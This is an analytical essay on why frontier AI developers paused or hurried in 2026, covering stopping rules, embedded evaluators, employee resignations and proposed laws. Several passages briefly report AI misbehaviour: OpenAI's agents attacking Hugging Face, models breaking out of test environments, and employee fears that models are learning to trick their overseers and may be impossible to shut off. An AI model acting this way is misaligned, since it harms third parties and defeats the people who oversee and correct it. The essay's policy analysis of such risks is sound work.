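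Muse reached the top of Apple's App Store in September 2026. That month, Zuckerberg revealed that Meta had delayed it by several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls Muse a model, but according to Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026), Meta delayed the agent. Meta may therefore have kept training the underlying models at full speed.

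Even so, several months is longer than any delay that OpenAI or Anthropic announced that autumn, and Meta was behind when it chose to wait. If Zuckerberg's account is right, this is the clearest case against the idea that trailing companies always hurry. But nobody outside Meta can check the original date, and an agent that people trust with their personal affairs might have failed commercially if Meta had released it too early.

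### Zuckerberg's case against a joint slowdown

Zuckerberg concluded from the delay that companies don't need to slow down together. He wrote that every laboratory has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace that safe training requires. He expects customers to reject agents that don't do what they ask, and courts and markets to punish companies whose AI causes harm.

His argument is strongest for faults that customers notice. It is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than a customer, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, or when the damage is more than the company could pay.

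Zuckerberg also said that Meta uses the vast majority of its computing power to serve people rather than to race towards AI that improves itself, and suggested that other developers could offer similar guarantees. Published figures would make this a useful promise, but the share of computing used for research is a poor measure of the pace of research. If Meta spent only a fifth of $145 billion on computing for research, it would still spend $29 billion.

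In October, after Meta released Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that the company had reached the frontier, and he again rejected a coordinated slowdown. Forlini argues that without Meta there might effectively be no slowdown, because the weakest member limits any joint effort.

Whether she is right depends on how far behind Meta is. Suppose it trails by six months, and every other leading developer halves its speed for a year. The others make six months of progress that year, while Meta makes twelve and catches up. The best model is then six months less advanced than it would have been without the slowdown, even though Meta refused to take part. But if Meta is already level with the others, the frontier doesn't slow at all.

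### Musk's support for pacing and xAI's releases

Elon Musk has supported a slowdown before, while he was trying to catch up. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He incorporated xAI in the same month.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, nearly caught up with the leaders in 2025 before Musk lost focus, according to Semafor's *Musk acts fast, but can it last?*. When it listed on the stock market in June 2026, its main model, Grok 4, was nearly a year old and ranked below models from more than ten competitors. Omni's *Glömda frågan vid hajpen* also reports that Musk had repeatedly postponed Grok 4's successor, Grok 5, which he had promised for the first three months of the year. As with Gemini 3.5 Pro, there is no sign that the company delayed the model deliberately.

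xAI then sped up. It began working with the coding company Cursor in April, agreed to buy it for $60 billion, and released Grok 4.5 with it in July. Musk planned frequent releases after that, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. He judged Grok 4.5 roughly comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which was not Anthropic's best model. xAI charged $2 for a million tokens of input and $6 for a million of output, against $5 and $25 for Opus 4.7, as NDTV reported in *Elon Musk Says SpaceXAI Is Closing In On Anthropic's AI Capabilities*.

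In September, Musk responded to Amodei's essay by writing "Dario is right". Altman promised to admit outside evaluators, but Musk's reply included no commitment from xAI. Within days Musk was promoting Grok 4.8, according to Mathrubhumi's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk to launch new AI models* (2026).

This isn't necessarily hypocrisy. If the danger comes only from the most advanced AI systems, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's race models, a trailing company can catch up without adding to it. But this view suits xAI, since its rivals would be the ones waiting. Business Standard reported that Musk also repeated a proposal for developers to let competitors examine their models before release. Competitors have the skill and motive to find faults. But they could also learn from what they saw or exaggerate a fault to delay a launch, and a company that is behind would gain most from either.

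### Does position explain more than success?

| Developer and period | Position | Decision | Slower when ahead, faster when behind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2021–22 | At or near the front | Kept LaMDA from the public | Yes |
| Google, early 2023 | Behind OpenAI | Accepted more risk and launched Bard | Yes |
| Meta, 2025–26 | Behind | Changed leaders and doubled spending | Yes |
| Meta, before September 2026 | Behind | Delayed Muse by several months | No |
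| Anthropic, February to June 2026 | Ahead by several months | Held back Mythos | Yes |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | In a close race at the front | Paused some training alone | Unclear |
| Google and xAI, autumn 2026 | Behind | Released several models | Yes |
| Meta, October 2026 | At the frontier, by its own account | Released Muse Wonder and rejected a slowdown | No |

Past success alone poorly predicts these decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic, which announced the pauses, sold more AI than anyone else, but they were also ahead, so their decisions don't show whether sales or their lead mattered. Google and Meta help separate the two because they were highly profitable but behind, and both changed their leadership and intensified their efforts. Anthropic was in the opposite situation in 2022, with a strong model but no sales, and it held the model back.

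Commercial success still affected how much the trailing companies could spend on AI. Meta had a reason to spend more after falling behind, and it could pay for this with its advertising profits. A poorer company in the same position might have had to give up.

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment only partly supports the idea that falling behind makes people take more risk. The leaders may instead have slowed down because they were the first to build models dangerous enough to require it, as OpenAI feared with Astra. If danger, rather than position in the race, explains the slowdown, Google, Meta and xAI can be expected to slow down when their models become equally dangerous.

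Muse Wonder may be an early test of this. According to Forlini, the testing firm Vals ranked it first on cybersecurity tasks, and Meta released it. But a high rank on such tasks doesn't mean a model is at OpenAI's Critical level. Wonder could also have come first because rivals had restricted their models more, as OpenAI does with Astra's riskiest abilities.

Five companies are too few to rule out coincidence. If two of the five slow down for reasons unrelated to their position, there is still a one in ten chance that they will be the two leaders. Choosing how to measure position after seeing who slowed down makes a match more likely, because the ranks depend on the test. For example, Neon came third on Artificial Analysis's overall index, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) reported in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, but first on the same firm's index for coding agents.

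The companies also differ in who controls them. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, and he opposed a joint slowdown both before and after he said Meta had caught up. His opinion may explain Meta's choices better than its position in the race does. Hassabis has no comparable control over Google, and only records of Google's internal discussions could show whether anyone there proposed waiting.

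Google also gains when its rival Anthropic does well. It invested $10 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 and plans to add up to $30 billion if Anthropic meets certain targets, Engadget reported. Being behind Anthropic should therefore hurt Google less than it hurts Meta or xAI, but Google still hurried to catch up.

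## Arrangements that make it easier to stop

When OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in 2026, their leaders decided when to stop and when to start again, and they could decide differently next time. A developer could instead decide in advance which results would make it stop, or let someone else decide. Researchers have tested several such arrangements on people who had put money into failing projects.

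### Experiments on giving up a failing project

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six ways of making people readier to give up a losing investment. Participants made an investment, received bad news about it and then decided how much more to put in. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, summarise the six instructions, which amounted to this:

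| Instruction | Further investment after bad news |
|---|---|
| List the advantages and drawbacks of each option | No clear reduction |
| Set minimum targets, and change course if results fall short | Lower |
| A poor result will not reflect badly on you | Lower |
| Your decisions show how able you are | No clear reduction |
| We will judge how you reach your decision | Lower |
| We will judge how well your first investment turned out | Higher |

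People who expect others to judge them by the result have a reason to try to rescue the project. If others will instead judge how carefully they decided, they can stop without looking incompetent. But the finding about accountability is uncertain. Other researchers later repeated that part of the study as closely as they could, then tried again with more participants and stronger instructions. Neither kind had any effect in either experiment.

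*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports that senior executives had a strong bias towards continuing with a failing new product. It tests five remedies, none of which removed the bias completely. Two gave the executives better information, by stressing either the uncertainty or what the money could earn elsewhere. Neither helped much, and having executives write their own stopping rules at launch didn't help much either. Having them commit at launch to a stopping rule they were given worked better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked marginally better still.

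The two studies had different results for rules that people write for themselves. Simonson and Staw's participants did invest less after setting their own targets. The results may differ because an executive who believes in a product sets a target so low that the product can hardly miss it.

It is also unclear how much it helps to give decision-makers more information. In an experiment by Pala and colleagues, students could invest up to €1 million more in a supermarket chain's failing strategy. Students without any aid invested about €624,000 on average, compared with €489,000 for those given a list of factors to monitor and €433,000 for those given a diagram of how the factors affect each other. The difference between the list and the diagram could easily be due to chance, and even the effect of the list was only borderline significant.

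The evidence that bringing in a new decision-maker reduces escalation is also mixed. Dunegan tested the idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. McNamara (2002) cites data from banks in which a change of top managers reduced commitment to losing courses of action. But Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) got mixed results when they repeated and extended Staw's original experiment to test the effect of a change of responsibility.

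Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, offer a reason why replacing people might fail. In their experiment, managers escalated because they had started out optimistic, whether or not they had made the first decision. A simplified version of their model looks like this:

Updated belief = a × new evidence + b × earlier belief + c × overall opinion of the product

A manager who reasons well weights the first two terms correctly and sets c to zero. Suppose an executive expected a model's safeguards to stop 95% of attacks, but they stop only 75% in a new test. If she trusts both figures equally, she should now expect the safeguards to stop 85%. If her enthusiasm for the model adds 5 points, she will expect 90%, and a new executive with the same enthusiasm would make the same mistake.

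For AI, this suggests that the person who decides on a release should not have trained the model or had high hopes for it at the start. Such people are rare in a company where most employees own shares and joined because they believed in the work. A new leader may even be in more of a hurry than the last one.

### Remedies that success never triggers

Boulding's executives had an obvious occasion to ask whether to continue because their product was losing money, but a developer whose revenue is doubling has no such occasion. If Anthropic had promised to reconsider its strategy when its annualised revenue fell below $50 billion, that promise would not have required it to reconsider in the autumn of 2026, when the figure was $81 billion.

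A minimum target can still work if it concerns what might go wrong. A developer could promise to stop training if its models leave their test environments more often than a set limit, however well they sell. It could also review each release on a fixed date, since bad results may not appear until there is an accident.

Judging how a decision was made, rather than how it turned out, is the easiest remedy to apply after a success, though it may not work. Even when nothing went wrong, a board can examine how executives decided to release a model and ask what evidence would have made them wait. This could catch a reckless decision that turned out well.

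Fear of looking foolish may matter more at a successful company, because stopping a model that might have earned billions is an expensive mistake if the danger wasn't real. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester studied innovation managers and found that giving up a promising project too early affected later escalation differently from sticking with a failing one. Anthropic held back its first Claude in 2022 and probably lost a large commercial advantage. If its leaders later saw that as a mistake, they may have become less willing to wait, though they did hold back Mythos in 2026.

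### What makes a stopping rule hold

A threshold in a safety framework is a stopping rule that the company can rewrite, like the rules Boulding's executives wrote for themselves. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after about two and a half years. Four things could make a company more likely to keep such a rule.

The first arrangement is to set the threshold before the company knows whether its next model will cross it, because afterwards the company can choose a number that lets the model through. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Dario Amodei's proposed law gives no values for its capability thresholds and leaves them to a qualified agency. If the agency needs two years to set them, companies will by then have models close to the likely thresholds and will lobby over the values.

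A rule must also say exactly what to measure and how. For example, a rule might allow a model to break out of its limits in at most 1% of tests. If the true rate is 2% and the company runs 100 tests, the model still has a 40% chance of passing, with one failure or none. With 1,000 tests, the chance of passing falls to about 1%. If the company may run the 100 tests three times and report only the best result, the chance rises to 79%. Unless the rule fixes the number of tests and attempts, a company can comply with it and still release a model whose true failure rate is above the limit.

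Computing power is much easier to count. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. But a developer can make a model more dangerous by using better methods with the same amount of computing, so the threshold is precise but measures something less important than how dangerous the model is.

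Someone other than the developer should judge whether a model has crossed the line. Mowshowitz wants independent audits of risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's AI transparency law separate from its own policy, which suggests to him that companies will produce one document for the law and another "for real".

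Finally, the rule has to be hard to change and expensive to break. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of the models it covers, but Congress would have to approve it. The bill also provides for daily fines, but their effect depends heavily on their size. Anthropic's revenue in October was about $220 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would be less than half of 1% of that, and a company would willingly pay it to sell a model that added 5% to its revenue.

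If a stopping rule is hard to change, a mistake in it can last a long time. Pala and colleagues object that a stopping condition fixed in advance makes it harder to work out what is happening. One answer is to make the rule easier to tighten than to loosen. A company could tighten its threshold at once but would have to announce any loosening 90 days ahead and get an outsider's consent. An executive who wanted to ship a model next week could not then loosen the rule in time.

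### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators, which Amodei described as a team from an independent organisation, such as METR, with ongoing access like an employee's. They would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He cited banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. OpenAI then made the same commitment.

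Embedded evaluators could learn things that no test of a finished model would reveal. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei saying that such evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. They might also make a pause more credible to rivals, who would not have to take the company's word for it. There is a little evidence that being watched helps people stop. McNamara cites an experiment by Kirby and Davis (1998) in which closer monitoring reduced escalation.

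According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. The voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September recommended similar steps for the industry. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and OpenAI with letting evaluators in but says they have not given them the kind of access employees have. He thinks the companies mean well and have little misconduct to hide, but that protecting their trade secrets makes full access expensive and annoying.

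That problem will be hard to remove, because the methods a company most wants to keep secret may be the ones that determine whether its models are safe. For example, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research rested largely on evidence that the company redacted. Bank supervisors can legally require banks to disclose confidential information, but an evaluator invited by a company can only complain if the company withholds something.

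Even full access would not give evaluators the power to stop a training run. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes Ted Lieu, a US congressman, who welcomed the evaluators but said they would have limited effect if Anthropic could not control its models. He asked Amodei to certify that the company could turn its models off. If evaluators found that it could not, they could at least report that specific failure.

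### Staff who object and staff who leave

Employees already have the access that evaluators want, and many have said that AI is moving too fast. In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

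Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, and Amodei signed it himself, so it was less of a revolt than it might seem. It asked governments to act but did not ask any employer to stop, so an executive could endorse it without changing any plans. Even so, company leaders could learn from it that many of their own staff would accept a slowdown. The reaction of OpenAI's employees when its board dismissed Altman showed that staff opinion matters.

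An employee who resigns gives up more than one who signs a letter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September with a warning that AI could kill all humans, and according to NDTV he left before his shares had vested. Giving up that money makes it easier to believe that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong. Jon Benton also resigned. By the end of November, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) had reported warnings from employees who feared that their companies' newest models were becoming too powerful to control and learning to trick the people overseeing them. Outsiders can't check these fears when only staff can use the model, so someone with access would have to investigate them.

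Employees who resign in protest can warn a company, but their departure can also leave fewer people inside to object. In a team of 50, for example, ten people might think the next model should be delayed. If six of them resign and the company replaces them with people who disagree, the share who favour delay falls from 20% to 8%. The remaining four may find it harder to speak up, and executives will hear fewer objections. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when dissatisfied members can easily leave, an organisation may lose the people most likely to improve it.

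OpenAI's history offers some support for that worry. When Anthropic's founders left over safety, OpenAI lost some of its strongest critics and gained a competitor. When two leading safety researchers resigned in 2024, Altman and Greg Brockman publicly defended the company's approach. The aftermath of the 2026 resignations was more hopeful, as Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown within days. But he gave other reasons, and nobody has shown that the resignations affected his timing.

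Employees' objections may have more effect when a company also has other reasons to stop. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed why organisations abandon AI systems and sorted the reasons into six groups. One group includes resistance from employees and protests by users and activists. In the real cases they examined, many of the reasons were unrelated to ethics. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may therefore be more likely to persuade her employer if she can show that it also creates legal liability.

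A company that wants to keep its critics has to give them a reason to stay, such as a direct route to the board or the right to speak to embedded evaluators without their manager's permission. Legal protection for whistleblowers would also help, because it lets people raise an alarm without first giving up their jobs.

### Laws that bind rivals together

Staff, evaluators and internal rules can all make one company readier to stop, but they do nothing about a rival that carries on. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough for this reason, since a single company that breaks its word could endanger the public. His November essay proposes a law for frontier developers only. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles:

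1. Developers would assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model could not help to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.
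5. The authorities could block models that reach a certain capability without matching safety and security.

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. If developers needed 120 days to build the next model, and each new model halved the time needed for the one after it, they would complete ten generations in about 240 days without a wait, nearly all of them in the last few months. With the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying, ten generations would take 380 days, and with a 60-day wait, 840. However fast the models became at research, a 60-day wait would limit developers to about six generations a year.

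The real effect would be smaller, because developers could keep using the previous model during the wait. They might also try to avoid the wait, which applies to a "much more capable" model, by producing a series of slightly better ones and claiming that none qualifies. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

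Others want more than a speed limit. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Representative Ro Khanna wants to ban AI that improves itself and make companies criminally liable for what their systems do. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour the milder approach of government incentives. Once automated research passed a preset threshold, these would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, and they prefer preparations that would have few downsides if the danger turned out to be small.

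### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Smaller companies fear a slowdown would lock them out of the market. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that its model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, he said that in an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, said smaller rivals could end up selling themselves to the leaders or going out of business.

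This objection is strong against a freeze that stops everyone where they are, but weaker against a rule that holds back only the most capable models, because a company six months behind could keep improving until it reached the threshold. The framework Anthropic published in June would also exempt most small firms. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework covers developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

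But a growing company would eventually cross those lines and face the same duties as Anthropic with far less money to meet them. The leaders would also have had years to influence the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes this complaint in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan. The best protection would be to give smaller developers a say in setting the thresholds, though those developers have their own interest in high thresholds.

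Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi, thinks the leading developers would profit directly from a slowdown. She told PYMNTS that most business customers don't use the newest models, so a developer could save billions on training and sell what it has. Anthropic's accounts show that recent models bring in most of its revenue, which seems to contradict her, but customers may have switched to those models because they were the best on offer. If every developer slowed down together, an old model would lose fewer customers to newer ones, so Mikhailov could still be right about a joint slowdown.

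In September, four consumers made a similar complaint in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would delay improvements for paying subscribers. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that leave customers worse off. The companies' leaders had endorsed slowing down within hours of each other, but public support for the same idea is not proof of an agreement, and the companies kept releasing models that autumn.

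The suit shows why voluntary coordination may be risky even for companies that want it. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. If Congress set the waiting period, each company would wait because the law required it, without having to make a deal with its rivals. This would answer the antitrust objection, but the waiting period would then depend on Congress and the regulator.

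### China and the regulator

President Trump has written that the only one happy about fears of AI is China. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so repeated waits could use up the lead. If American companies trained two new frontier models a year, waited 60 days each time and made no progress during the waits, they would lose four months of progress a year. At that rate, the lead would last between 18 months and three years if China kept up its pace.

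Amodei's reply is to slow China down too, by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment and cutting off remote access to data centres. If those controls also slowed Chinese developers by four months a year, the lead would stay the same. But the controls are harder to enforce than a rule for a handful of American companies. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, prefers a negotiated freeze in both countries. Amodei has written that any agreement with China needs "ironclad verifiability" or must be so limited that cheating would not threaten the country's survival.

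Le Pogam also objects that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. A regulator could be incompetent, favour the companies it supervises or block a model for political reasons. Chris Selland, who teaches entrepreneurship, told PYMNTS that he doubts government evaluators would know enough, and suggested that the industry run its own oversight, as American stockbrokers do. An industry body would know more, but its members would share the interest in continuing that the law is supposed to restrain.

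Fixed thresholds would limit what a bad regulator could do, because a company could show a court that its model had met them. Amodei also wants to avoid relying on one authority. Under his plan, states could impose stricter rules than the federal government, and companies would still have to pay for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they obeyed every safety rule. Mowshowitz agrees with keeping liability but says it isn't enough on its own, and the worst disasters would cost more than any company could pay.

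For now, the president is the main obstacle to a binding law. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats have at least 250 seats in the new House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to bring it to a vote. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks that much support might be possible for narrower measures, including whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports to Congress, and a requirement that companies secure their models against theft before training more powerful ones.
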